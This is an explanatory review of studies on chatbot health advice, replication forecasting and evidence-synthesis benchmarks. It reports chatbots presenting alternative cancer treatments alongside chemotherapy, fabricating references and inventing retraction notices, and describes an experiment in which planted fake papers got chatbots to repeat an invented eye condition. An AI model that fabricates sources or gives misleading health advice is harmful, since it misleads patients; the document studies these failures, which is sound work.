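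One widely repeated figure from the audit is probably wrong. According to BMJ Group's press release, 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were *highly* problematic. The five chatbots together gave only 49 such answers, so the other four would have given 20 between them. That gap is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that quality didn't differ significantly between chatbots. On ScienceAlert, Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, gives 58% as the share of Grok's answers that were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. Those shares fit the audit's total of 124 problematic answers, leaving 44 for Gemini and DeepSeek. Grok did give more highly problematic answers than chance would predict, but probably fewer than 29.

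### False balance

The raters paid particular attention to false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equally credible. False balance counted towards an answer's overall rating, so an answer could be rated problematic even if it contained no false statements.

The clearest example is the question of which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for treating cancer. The chatbots warned that such therapies are unproven, but Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments* reports that they gave acupuncture, herbal medicine and "cancer-fighting diets" the same consideration as chemotherapy. Some even directed people to clinics that offer these treatments, according to HealthDay. Someone who hopes to avoid chemotherapy could read the correct warning and still come away with a list of things to try instead.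 Meta AI declined to answer a question on this subject, one of only two refusals in the audit, and suggested asking a medical professional.

False balance can also make a settled question look open. Tiller told the Inquirer that Grok's answer about COVID-19 vaccines suggested a debate, although scientists agree that the vaccines help protect against severe illness and death.

Admitting real uncertainty is different from false balance. One of the audit's questions was whether the carnivore diet, made up almost entirely of meat and other animal foods, is healthy. *Common questions and misconceptions about diets* describes a study of four carnivore meal plans designed to meet the needs of average adults. All four fell short of recommended levels of thiamin, magnesium, calcium and vitamin C, and they contained far too little fibre. A good answer would state these shortfalls firmly but express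 much less certainty about how the diet affects the risk of heart disease over several decades. Setting the shortfalls against testimonials from people who feel better on the diet would be false balance, while saying that the diet certainly causes heart attacks would overstate the evidence.

The difference helps explain why Tiller and colleagues criticised the chatbots both for hedging and for sounding too certain. They reported few caveats or disclaimers, yet by Ticong's figures 179 of the 250 answers recommended consulting a medical expert. Both can be true if the missing caveats were about the evidence. Advice to see a doctor, though often sensible, doesn't tell the reader whether a treatment works. The advice also wasn't a reliable sign of a good answer. Gemini gave it most often, in 44 of its 50 answers, and had the fewest highly problematic answers, but Grok gave it more often than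 ChatGPT or Meta AI and did worst.

Readers couldn't easily check the answers. The researchers asked for ten scientific references with each closed question, but no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts, and some of the papers listed didn't exist.

### Ten hard questions on each subject

The researchers acknowledge that their leading questions may have made the chatbots look worse than they are in ordinary use. One of them, the sports nutrition scientist Asker Jeukendrup, defends the questions in *When AI gets health questions wrong* by arguing that real ones are also shaped by headlines, fear and earlier beliefs. Tiller similarly says that people who already think raw milk is good for them will ask about it in those terms. This is a good reason to test leading questions, but nobody knows what share of real questions are like the ones in the audit. The audit's 50% figure is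 therefore not an estimate of how often chatbots mislead people.

Other tests suggest that the problem goes beyond leading questions. Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots, including GPT-4o, on questions from patients seeking medical advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports their results: the share of problematic answers ranged from 22% for Claude to 43% for Llama, and the share of unsafe ones from 5% to 13%. In a much larger test, covered by Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, 20 models went along with medical misinformation about a third of the time.

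The comparison between subjects is less reliable than 50 ratings per subject would suggest, because those ratings come from only ten questions, each asked once of each of the five chatbots. Chatbots are trained on much the same text and often make the same mistakes, so one badly chosen question can produce five bad ratings. Nutrition had 25 more problematic answers than vaccines, but five questions could account for that gap if every chatbot gave problematic answers to them.

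Right answers are also harder to define on some subjects than on others. Experts can easily agree that hepatitis B vaccines are effective, but one of the athletic performance questions, "Will women ever beat men in an elite marathon?", asks for a prediction, and it's unclear how an answer could lead anyone to an ineffective treatment. All 250 answers also came from chatbots, so the audit can't show whether a search engine, a gym instructor or a busy doctor would have done any better.

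Tiller and colleagues claim more than their results support when they write that chatbots "do not reason or weigh evidence". Their ratings show that many answers were poor, but not why. A model might have weighed the evidence badly, failed to use what it had learned in training, or answered the question as worded.

### What the models know about nutrition

*Comparative analysis of AI on human nutrition knowledge* (Bragazzi, Monica and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots with a questionnaire long used to measure what people know about food. Its 88 points cover dietary recommendations, food groups, healthy choices, and the links between diet, disease and weight. The researchers tested each chatbot on 10 January 2024 and again a week later, and the scoring pattern was the same.

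| | Score out of 88 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 82 |
| Dietetics students (average) | 79.3 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 79 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 78 |
| Google Bard (now Gemini) | 70 |
| English students (average) | 67.7 |

The students' scores come from a study, published in 2016, of 96 nutrition or dietetics students and 89 English students in the UK. The questionnaire may well have been in the chatbots' training data. Even if it wasn't, chatbots are well suited to its questions, which mostly test established facts and official advice that appear in similar words on thousands of web pages. The questionnaire doesn't test whether a model can tell a strong study from a weak one.

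Supplements are a harder test. In *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT in Japanese whether each of Japan's 30 best-selling supplements was effective against cancer, diabetes, obesity, constipation, joint pain and high blood pressure. The supplements included garlic, turmeric, collagen and royal jelly. They put each question once to GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 and once to GPT-4o in September 2024.

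Two physicians sorted the 360 answers into "effective", "uncertain" and "not effective". They used the same categories to rate the evidence for each use, based on supplement reports from Japan's National Institute of Health and Nutrition. GPT-4's answers matched the evidence 56% of the time and GPT-4o's 59%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

GPT-4o called a supplement effective in only 18 of its 180 answers, so at least 56 of its 74 errors were something other than unjustified endorsements. Many were probably confusions between "no effect" and "uncertain", since most of the supplements belonged in one of those two categories. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to try a supplement, because a lack of good studies leaves open the possibility of a benefit, which good trials that found none would largely rule out. But the physicians had to devise their own rules for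 separating the two categories, and different rules would have produced different scores.

The wording of the answers is more worrying. Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "may help" or "possibly effective" in 297 of the 360 answers. In GRADE's standard wording, "may" signals low certainty. If a model uses such phrases in more than four answers out of five, readers can't use them to judge the evidence.

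The answers also often gave biological mechanisms when readers needed results from human trials. In one, ChatGPT wrote that garlic might help with obesity, then said it could speed up metabolism, reduce appetite and stop fat building up. In another, it wrote that black vinegar couldn't definitively be said to affect cancer directly, but might reduce the risk by neutralising free radicals. Plausible mechanisms are easy to find for almost any food, and most never lead to a treatment that works. Offering one after admitting that the evidence is lacking partly undermines the admission, which is another form of false balance.

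### How good knowledge can go with poor advice

The questionnaire and the audit measure different things. A model can score well on the questionnaire by recalling the accepted answers, and it loses only one point for each wrong one. The quality of its advice about supplements depends on which claims it mentions, how much space it gives each, and whether it tells the user when the best answer may be to buy nothing. One dangerous suggestion can make an otherwise accurate reply harmful.

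A 2024 German test of ChatGPT, *What is the potential of ChatGPT for qualified patient information?*, found both sound and unsound advice. A commission of specialists gave nearly the top mark to its answers to a general question about three rheumatic diseases. When asked about complementary medicine, ChatGPT recommended many specific remedies, especially for rheumatoid arthritis, and the great majority would not have stood up to scientific scrutiny. It did better on the other two diseases, where it was more likely to advise against such remedies and stress conventional treatment.

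Models can also fail to apply general rules they know, so a chatbot that answers every question about food groups correctly might still produce a poor meal plan. In a March 2026 study described in the Oman Observer article, researchers in Turkey asked five chatbots for three-day meal plans for fictional overweight 15-year-olds. On average, the plans contained about 700 fewer calories a day than a dietitian's. The researchers warned that following such plans for long could put teenagers at risk of malnutrition and eating disorders.

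### Why nutrition might do worse than vaccines

Eickhoff's explanation is that vaccines and cancer have large, well-organised bodies of evidence, whereas rigorous studies of diet are scarcer. This difference is well established, as the low GRADE ratings in nutrition reviews show. But a model can still give a good answer by saying that the evidence is weak, so the explanation works only if models do this less reliably than they repeat a settled conclusion. The supplement study suggests that this was true in 2023 and 2024, although it included no well-studied treatments for comparison.

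Another possibility is that the web contains fewer corrections of nutrition myths than of vaccine myths. Health agencies and fact-checkers have rebutted vaccine claims for years, but hardly anyone has written about whether chlorella relieves joint pain. The Inquirer describes an experiment in which researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" in 2024 and put fake papers about it online, which included the statement "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning the condition to users who described their symptoms. So a few false documents can be enough to get chatbots to repeat a claim when no other source contradicts it. Nobody has shown that nutrition myths have fewer rebuttals per false claim than vaccine myths do, or that this accounts for the difference in the audit.

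Jeukendrup blames commercial claims and pseudoscience, which he says saturate nutrition and sport. Liu and colleagues cite a study from Bahrain in which more than 80% of the information about supplements on social media was incorrect or potentially misleading. *Preferences and recommendations from content creators on carnivore diets* found that creators contradicted one another on most foods and agreed mainly in favouring red meat. But there is also a huge amount of misinformation about vaccines, the topic on which the chatbots did best, so the amount of bad text can't be the whole explanation. Commercial text might do more damage because it sounds scientific, or because fewer experts reply to it, but both ideas are guesses.

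Companies may also put more effort into post-training on subjects where a bad answer could kill someone or cause a scandal. The Inquirer reports that Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on training data for a model released in April 2026, and that OpenAI has been working with more than 250, but these figures don't separate work on vaccines from work on diets. Meta AI's two refusals in the audit, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, are consistent with special training on a few sensitive subjects.

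There is good evidence that nutrition has weaker studies and that much of what people read about supplements is misleading, but no direct evidence that either causes the chatbots' poor answers. No one has measured whether subjects also differ in how much debunking they get or how much effort they receive in post-training. To make progress, researchers could take ten nutrition claims and ten vaccine claims with the same GRADE rating, ask chatbots about them in the same words, and count how many web pages support and rebut each one. If the chatbots still did worse on nutrition, weak studies wouldn't be the reason.

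### Newer models and HealthBench

Tiller told the New York Times that chatbots probably give better answers now than they did in his audit, though he doubts that every problem has gone. Results from 2026 models also suggest improvement, but on less controversial subjects. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots on 11 questions about a wrist injury. The researchers found inaccurate or misleading statements in four of Copilot's answers and four of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, but in none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and they judged none of the 44 answers potentially harmful. Few people promote false cures for torn wrist cartilage, so these results are weak evidence of how well chatbots answer questions about raw milk or supplements.

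References remained a weak point in the rosacea study. ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18% and 50% of its references, depending on the question, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated between 10% and 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which makes its claims harder to check but is less misleading than citing invented papers.

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, is a much larger test. It consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria. A language model marks each answer against these criteria, adding points for what a good answer should contain and deducting them for faults. At the test's release, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o 32%.

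HealthBench tests for some of the problems found in the audit. Its accuracy criteria consider whether a reply reflects medical consensus and admits uncertainty where the evidence is limited, and one group of its conversations focuses on uncertainty. A model should therefore lose points if it hedges about everything or always sounds certain.

But a high overall score doesn't show that a model tracks evidence quality. The score also includes points for completeness, clear communication and asking for missing information, so a model could raise its score a lot by asking better follow-up questions while treating weak studies as it did before. Even on a question about evidence, a model that has memorised the accepted verdict on a supplement earns the same points as one that can judge the trials. To distinguish memorisation from judgement, researchers would have to test models on claims too new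 to have an accepted verdict, or swap the study designs as in the learning styles example.

Physicians' marks also don't measure what people do with the advice. Eickhoff describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 in which chatbots on their own reached the right medical answer almost 95% of the time. Members of the public using the same chatbots reached it less than 35% of the time, and people without a chatbot did at least as well.

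## Can models tell which published findings will hold up?

Ego depletion and power posing are two of the best-known psychology findings that did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Power posing is the idea that holding an expansive posture for a minute or two changes a person's hormones and makes them bolder. Both reached a wide audience through books and talks before larger studies in the 2010s found little or no sign of the main effects. A chatbot that warns a user about either idea may only be repeating what psychologists and journalists have written about those failures.

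Famous failures are therefore a poor test of whether a model can judge a finding from the paper itself. A fair test needs findings that researchers have tried to replicate but haven't yet published the results for.

### What models remember about retracted papers

Even models' memory of which papers have been retracted is less reliable than one might expect. A journal retracts a paper by formally withdrawing it, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models that anyone can download, without giving them web access. The test used 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, all withdrawn at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract of each paper and asked whether the journal had retracted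 it.

OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). Thelwall also gave the models titles and abstracts from a set of 34,070 articles that were still in good standing, and only about 0.06% of the usable answers wrongly reported a retraction. With the full text, the figure was 0.11%.

Retractions are so rare that even this false-alarm rate matters. If journals have retracted one paper in 1,000, then among 100,000 papers, a model with the average rates from this test would spot 15 of the 100 retracted ones and wrongly flag about 57 others. It would probably do worse, because most retracted papers are much more obscure than the ones Thelwall chose.

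All three models recognised the same 14 papers, when chance would predict fewer than one, so they did remember something. But their explanations were often wrong, and some included long, official-looking retraction notices that the models had invented. When they answered "no", they often wrote that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, as if they had searched the text for a notice instead of using their memory. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling them to answer "from its title and abstract". A plainer question might have produced more correct answers.

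Thelwall also asked the models whether the articles in good standing contained clear errors of method. Gemma found such errors in at least 97% of the articles it judged in each journal, and GPT OSS found them in more than 90% in most journals. A manual check of 30 articles found some false accusations, some trivial slips and only two plausible problems. Finding fault with nearly every article doesn't help a reader decide which ones to trust.

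A chatbot with web search can avoid much of the problem if it looks up a paper's status. Search is less useful for a new finding, because nobody has yet tried to repeat it.

### How well people forecast replications

Researchers have often used prediction markets to forecast replications. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if a study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 70 cents, the traders as a group think the study has about a 70% chance of replicating. *Replication Markets* (2020) combines four such projects, in which the markets predicted the right outcome for 73% of 104 studies. Ordinary surveys were somewhat less accurate.

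Predicting which findings will replicate doesn't depend entirely on expertise. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a PhD in psychology judged 27 prominent findings and were right 59% of the time, or 67% when the researchers told them how strong the original evidence was. Plausibility is therefore some guide to whether a finding will replicate, and knowing the strength of the evidence improves the prediction. A language model could in principle use both.

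The SCORE replication programme also collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers. One team ran surveys and prediction markets, while the other, repliCATS, had groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts with 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%. The New York Times (2026) also reports that SCORE's experts were right about three-quarters of the time, but gives the number of replications as 132.

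Both methods had an AUC of 0.76. AUC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher score to a randomly chosen finding that replicated than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy counts a forecast of 51% and a forecast of 99% as equally right or wrong. The Brier score also takes confidence into account. For each claim, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the finding replicated, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast and squares the difference, then averages the results over all the claims:

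Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)².

Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always says 0.5 misses by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. Someone who always says 0.7, when 70% of the findings do replicate, scores

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Overconfidence hurts the score a lot. If the same person had said 0.95 each time, they would have scored about 0.27, which is worse than always saying 0.5.

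The person who always says 0.7 gets a better score than 0.25 without distinguishing one finding from another, because findings that usually replicate are easier to forecast than findings that replicate half the time. So statisticians split the Brier score into three parts. Uncertainty measures how hard the task is, and is greatest when half the findings replicate. Calibration measures whether findings given a 60% chance replicate about 60% of the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the findings that replicate from those that don't.

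### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) is a public competition for automated forecasts. Teams received hundreds of earlier replication outcomes for training, then estimated each new claim's chance of replicating on a scale from 0 to 1. They saw the claim's wording, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect). One claim was that people who noticed more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time (p = .006). The outcomes in the first round were unpublished, so a system couldn't succeed by memorizing them.

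The table shows how each team's best entry did in each round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | about 45 points | 32 points |

In round 1, every team did better than random numbers but worse than assigning 0.5 to every claim. About half the claims replicated whether a system had rated them highly or not, so the scores carried almost no information.

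In round 2, teams could also train on the outcomes from round 1, and the results were much better. According to the Center for Open Science, all 15 teams beat 0.25, including the eight that had not done so in round 1. Of the claims that the systems rated in their top fifth, about 78% replicated, compared with about 33% of those in the bottom fifth. The organisers' preprint, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%.

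A team could have beaten 0.25 in round 2 without reading any of the claims, because predicting 0.55 for every one would have scored 0.2475. The gap between the top and bottom fifths is better evidence that the systems had learned something about individual claims. But predicting success for every claim would have been right 55% of the time, only eight percentage points below the median accuracy.

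Round 3 used claims about health behaviour, which are closer to the popular health advice that chatbots give. The Center for Open Science reports that only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The systems still separated stronger claims from weaker ones. Of the claims they rated in the top fifth, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of those in the bottom fifth. But the systems were too confident about the claims they rated highest.

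One likely reason is that fewer claims replicated in round 3 than in the earlier rounds teams had learned from, where more than half did. A forecaster who predicted 0.535 for every round 3 claim, roughly the average rate in the first two rounds, would have scored about 0.254 and lost to the baseline. So a team could rank the claims well and still fall behind because the overall rate had changed. The round 3 claims also came from a different replication project, and the systems may have partly learned features specific to SCORE's claims.

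The round was also small, with 41 claims. A team's top fifth held about eight claims, of which about five replicated, compared with two or three in its bottom fifth. Many teams probably chose the same claims, so averaging over 15 teams doesn't make the result much more certain.

The organisers want systems that consistently score below 0.20, so that automated forecasts are useful for evaluating research. A system could score about 0.20 by sorting claims into two equal groups, one where 72% replicate and one where 28% do, and giving each claim its group's replication rate as its probability, but it would still be wrong about more than a quarter of the claims.

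It's unclear how much of the progress came from language models. The organisers allowed any automated method, including language models and agents built on them, and have not broken down the scores by method. They promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. The teams also trained their systems on past replications, so their results don't show how well ChatGPT or Claude would do if someone pasted in an abstract and asked whether the finding would hold up.

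### Are machines now as good as people?

SCORE's own three machine systems failed to distinguish findings that replicated from findings that didn't, although their assessments moderately matched experts' judgements. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems, which drew on methods such as artificial prediction markets, measured features of papers and maps of how papers' arguments fit together. The researchers designed them to predict what experts would say. Experts' forecasts are wrong a quarter of the time, so a rough approximation of them may lose most of the useful signal.

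Another artificial market shows that a system can give plausible predictions without distinguishing strong claims from weak ones. For *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), researchers trained trading bots on 402 replication outcomes, using 41 features of each claim. In April 2023, they ran markets with bots alone, people alone, or both. A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, notes that the bots-only market predicted success for all 30 test claims, with prices between about 0.62 and 0.76. The review, prepared partly with AI, also notes that people without bots did best in psychology, but each field had only five claims, too few to rank the methods.

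The Challenge systems have improved on this. The organisers write that the best entries in round 2 matched or beat earlier predictions about the same claims, depending on the comparison. The typical entry's AUC of 0.66 is well below the 0.76 that SCORE's human forecasters reached, though the human score rests on only 37 replications. In April 2026, before round 3, Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science told The New York Times that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but would need to be much more accurate before it could be used on its own.

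### The problem of writing style

A system that reads papers may learn how reliable papers sound instead of what makes them reliable. This objection came up over a model researchers trained on the text of 388 replicated studies. According to Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”*, they applied it to more than 14,000 psychology papers and estimated that just over 40% would replicate.

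A 2023 reply, *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, raises two problems. Some papers appeared more than once in the training data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is if one copy ends up in the training set and another in the test set. The model's scores also correlated with language style, which doesn't cause a finding to replicate.

Style could still help a forecaster, since careful researchers may write more precisely, and people with weak results may describe them more vaguely or promote them harder. But style stops being a useful clue when people change how they write, and researchers can now ask a chatbot to make a weak paper read like a strong one. A system that relied on style would then give the weak paper a better score, even though its evidence hadn't changed.

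Researchers could test whether a model responds to a paper's evidence or its writing style by rewriting a set of papers in a different style while keeping every number and design detail the same. They could then restore the original wording and change the sample size or p-value. A model that tracks evidence quality should react much more to the changed numbers than to the changed prose.

### Simulated participants

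Researchers can also use language models in place of a study's participants. They give a model the original experiment's questions many times, treat its replies as if they came from participants, and check whether the original effect appears.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested this with 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project from 2018. Nine had replicated with people and five hadn't. One of the nine found that people are more willing to travel 20 minutes to save $20 on a cheap item than on an expensive one.

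The researchers used GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and collected 1,000 replies for each experimental setup. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are.

They measured success with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of studies the simulation marked as replicable that had replicated) and recall (the share of the replicable studies that it found). The headline result is an F1 of 77% for Mistral. Its figures imply that it marked six of the 11 usable studies as replicable, was right about five of them, and missed two others that had replicated, so it was right about eight of the 11 overall.

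That is hardly better than answering "replicates" every time, which would have been right about seven of those 11 studies and had an F1 of 78%. Mistral did correctly mark three of the four studies that failed to replicate, which are the ones researchers most want to find. But the results depended heavily on the temperature. Mistral's F1 ranged from 36% at the lowest setting to 80% at the highest, where only five studies were usable. GPT-4o was right about six of ten usable studies at a temperature of 0.5, but only three of ten at 1.0.

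Some of the apparent successes may have little to do with psychology. At low temperatures, a model often gives nearly the same reply 1,000 times. If the replies don't vary at all, researchers can't calculate an effect, and Saynova and colleagues counted such cases as failed replications. A model could therefore appear to identify an unreliable finding just by repeating itself. When the replies varied slightly, the effects could look implausibly large, with the biggest reaching 21.6 on a scale where no effect in the Many Labs project, including the original studies, exceeded 2.

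The models' training data may also include descriptions of these experiments, some of which are in textbooks. A model that gives the textbook answer to the shopping question is recalling the finding, even though the researchers asked it to act like a shopper.

An older study shows why reproducing many published effects isn't enough to show that a model can tell which findings will hold up. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), Cui, Li and Zhou had GPT-4 act as the participant in 154 published experiments, and it reproduced 76% of the main effects. If those effects were no more reliable than the ones SCORE tested, about half of which replicated, GPT-4 must have reproduced many that would fail with real people. The effects may have been more reliable, but without new human data for the same experiments, we can't tell whether a high reproduction rate means that the model simulates people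 well or repeats the literature's mistakes.

### Predicting a result is different from judging a claim

The strongest results for language models come from predicting the results of experiments. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., *Nature*, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. These had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects, such as how much a message changed people's opinions. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how different people would respond with and without each message, and took the difference between the simulated responses as its prediction.

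The predictions were about as accurate as pooled forecasts from humans. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects in an earlier working paper on a similar set of experiments, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The correlation stayed high for experiments whose results weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain the result. In 15 much larger studies that each tested many treatments, the correlations were lower but still similar to those of expert forecasters.

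GPT-4 had also done well in a smaller test. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked it to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

A model from 2023 can predict new experiments very well, yet systems built in 2025 and 2026 struggle to say which published findings will replicate. Predicting new experiments is easier because a forecaster can score well by seeing that one message is more persuasive than another. Publication bias has already filtered the published findings, so nearly every paper reports a positive result and most of the claims sound plausible. A model judging them has to work out which results are real and which are due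 to luck, bias or a mistake.

Errors about effect size also matter more when judging whether a finding will replicate. In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 estimated effects to be about twice their actual size. This does little harm when the aim is to rank messages. But in SCORE, the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10 on replication. A model that doubled the true effect would predict 0.20, which gives little reason to doubt the published 0.25.

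Many published claims don't come from experiments with messages. One in the Challenge links young people's expectations about having children to whether they went to college. A simulated participant can answer a survey question about either, but the claim is about how the two are related in a real population and whether other differences between the young people explain the relationship.

The two abilities are still related. If a model could accurately predict what a careful new experiment would find, a large gap between its prediction and a published result would be a good reason to repeat the study. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this use, among others. Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone, which suggests that the model and the people made partly different mistakes.

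### Current models

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the clearest recent evidence on predicting results comes from machine learning, not psychology. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues gave five recent models a working program, its score on a task and an idea for changing it. The models had to predict the new score without seeing the result. Three of the five (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3) had written the ideas and carried them out, producing 269 usable outcomes. The researchers found no sign that models favoured their own ideas.

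| Model | Predicted the right direction | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 |

More reasoning helped the three strongest models and raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49. All five models underestimated large changes, the opposite of GPT-4's mistake in the survey experiments. A correction that works in one field could therefore make predictions worse in another.

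These models can evidently predict results that are new to them. But they were given the full code change, and the ideas they judged included the ones that failed. A reader of a psychology journal has neither advantage. Researchers would learn more by asking the same models to predict unpublished replication results for newly published psychology claims, and comparing those predictions with a simple rule based on p-values and sample sizes. If the models did no better than the rule, their wider knowledge wouldn't be improving their predictions.

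### Letting a model run the replication

A model could also test a finding directly. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) took 39 claims that people had already tried to replicate for SCORE, some successfully and some not. They built an agent that lets a language model search the web and write and run programs, and tried it with GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o3. The agent had to find suitable new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the result met the standard for a successful replication.

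The agents were good at designing and running analyses but had trouble finding new data. When people already have the data, an agent could save them much of the work. But 19 of the 39 claims came from experiments, and researchers had to recruit new participants to test those claims.

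## Can models judge the strength of a whole body of studies?

A doctor who wants to know whether a treatment works usually looks for a systematic review, which takes a team more than a year on average to produce. Companies now offer language-model research assistants that find studies and write a conclusion in minutes. These systems do some parts of a review well. Bobrovitz (2025), in *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models*, describes one called otto-SR that caught 96.7% of the relevant studies during screening, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers. It also extracted data more accurately, at 93.1% compared with 79.7%.

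Judging what the studies show together is harder because the reviewer has to decide how much to trust each one, combine the results, and say how certain the answer is.

### The MedEvidence benchmark

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and checked whether they reached the reviewers' conclusions. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions, each asking whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model gets the full text of each relevant study if it is freely available, or the abstract if not, and chooses one of five answers:

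- Higher, or lower: the reviewers found a difference, even if they wrote only that the treatment "may" have an effect.
- No difference: the reviewers reported no difference, or no significant difference.
- Uncertain effect: the reviewers analysed the data but were too unsure to draw a conclusion.
- Insufficient data: no study had enough data on the question to analyse.

The researchers tested 24 models available by May 2025. DeepSeek V3 did best, answering 62.4% of the questions correctly, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Random guessing would score 20%. When DeepSeek V3 had to answer from memory, without the studies, its score fell to 32%, so the studies improved its answers. But every model got the same 53 questions wrong, about a fifth of the benchmark.

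### A question that every model got wrong

One of the 53 concerns schoolchildren and staff who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19. They could either stay home for ten days or keep coming to school and take a test every day. The question is whether daily testing led to more infections, counting anyone with a positive PCR test.

In the only available trial, symptomatic infections were an estimated 4% less common with daily testing, with a plausible range from 25% less common to 22% more common. DeepSeek V3 reported that the difference wasn't significant and answered "no difference".

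The Cochrane reviewers answered "uncertain effect" for two reasons. Many staff test results were missing, with data from only 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used daily testing. The plausible range was also too wide to rule out either a benefit or a harm. GRADE calls these problems risk of bias and imprecision. DeepSeek V3 had the full text but mentioned neither. It also relied on the figure for symptomatic infections, although the question included people without symptoms.

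In another of the 53 questions, DeepSeek V3 accepted a study's flawed analysis. In a trial of methylphenidate for people with Parkinson's disease, fatigue fell significantly in the group taking the drug but not in the placebo group. The model concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. But if fatigue had fallen by, say, six points with the drug and four with the placebo, only the first drop might be significant, even though the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no significant difference.

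### Mistaking weak evidence for no effect

DeepSeek V3's answer about daily testing presents a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence that there is none. A head teacher who read "no difference" might conclude that daily testing was as safe as isolation, but the trial did not settle whether it was.

MedEvidence roughly measures this confusion. All 24 models did poorly when the right answer was "uncertain effect", and the better ones often chose "no difference" instead. They did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower".

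The measurement is rough because the benchmark blurs the same distinction. Its "no difference" category includes reviews that found only no *significant* difference, and the basic prompt listed the five answers without defining them. One question is whether closing a small hole in the heart with a device prevents strokes better than drugs do. None of the three trials found a significant difference when the researchers counted every patient in their assigned group, but one came close (p = .08) and found a clear benefit among patients who had followed their assigned treatment. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", which the benchmark counts as wrong because the 2015 Cochrane review reported no difference. Trials published in 2017 found that closure reduces strokes in carefully selected patients, so the model's answer was reasonable.

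### Counting studies instead of combining them

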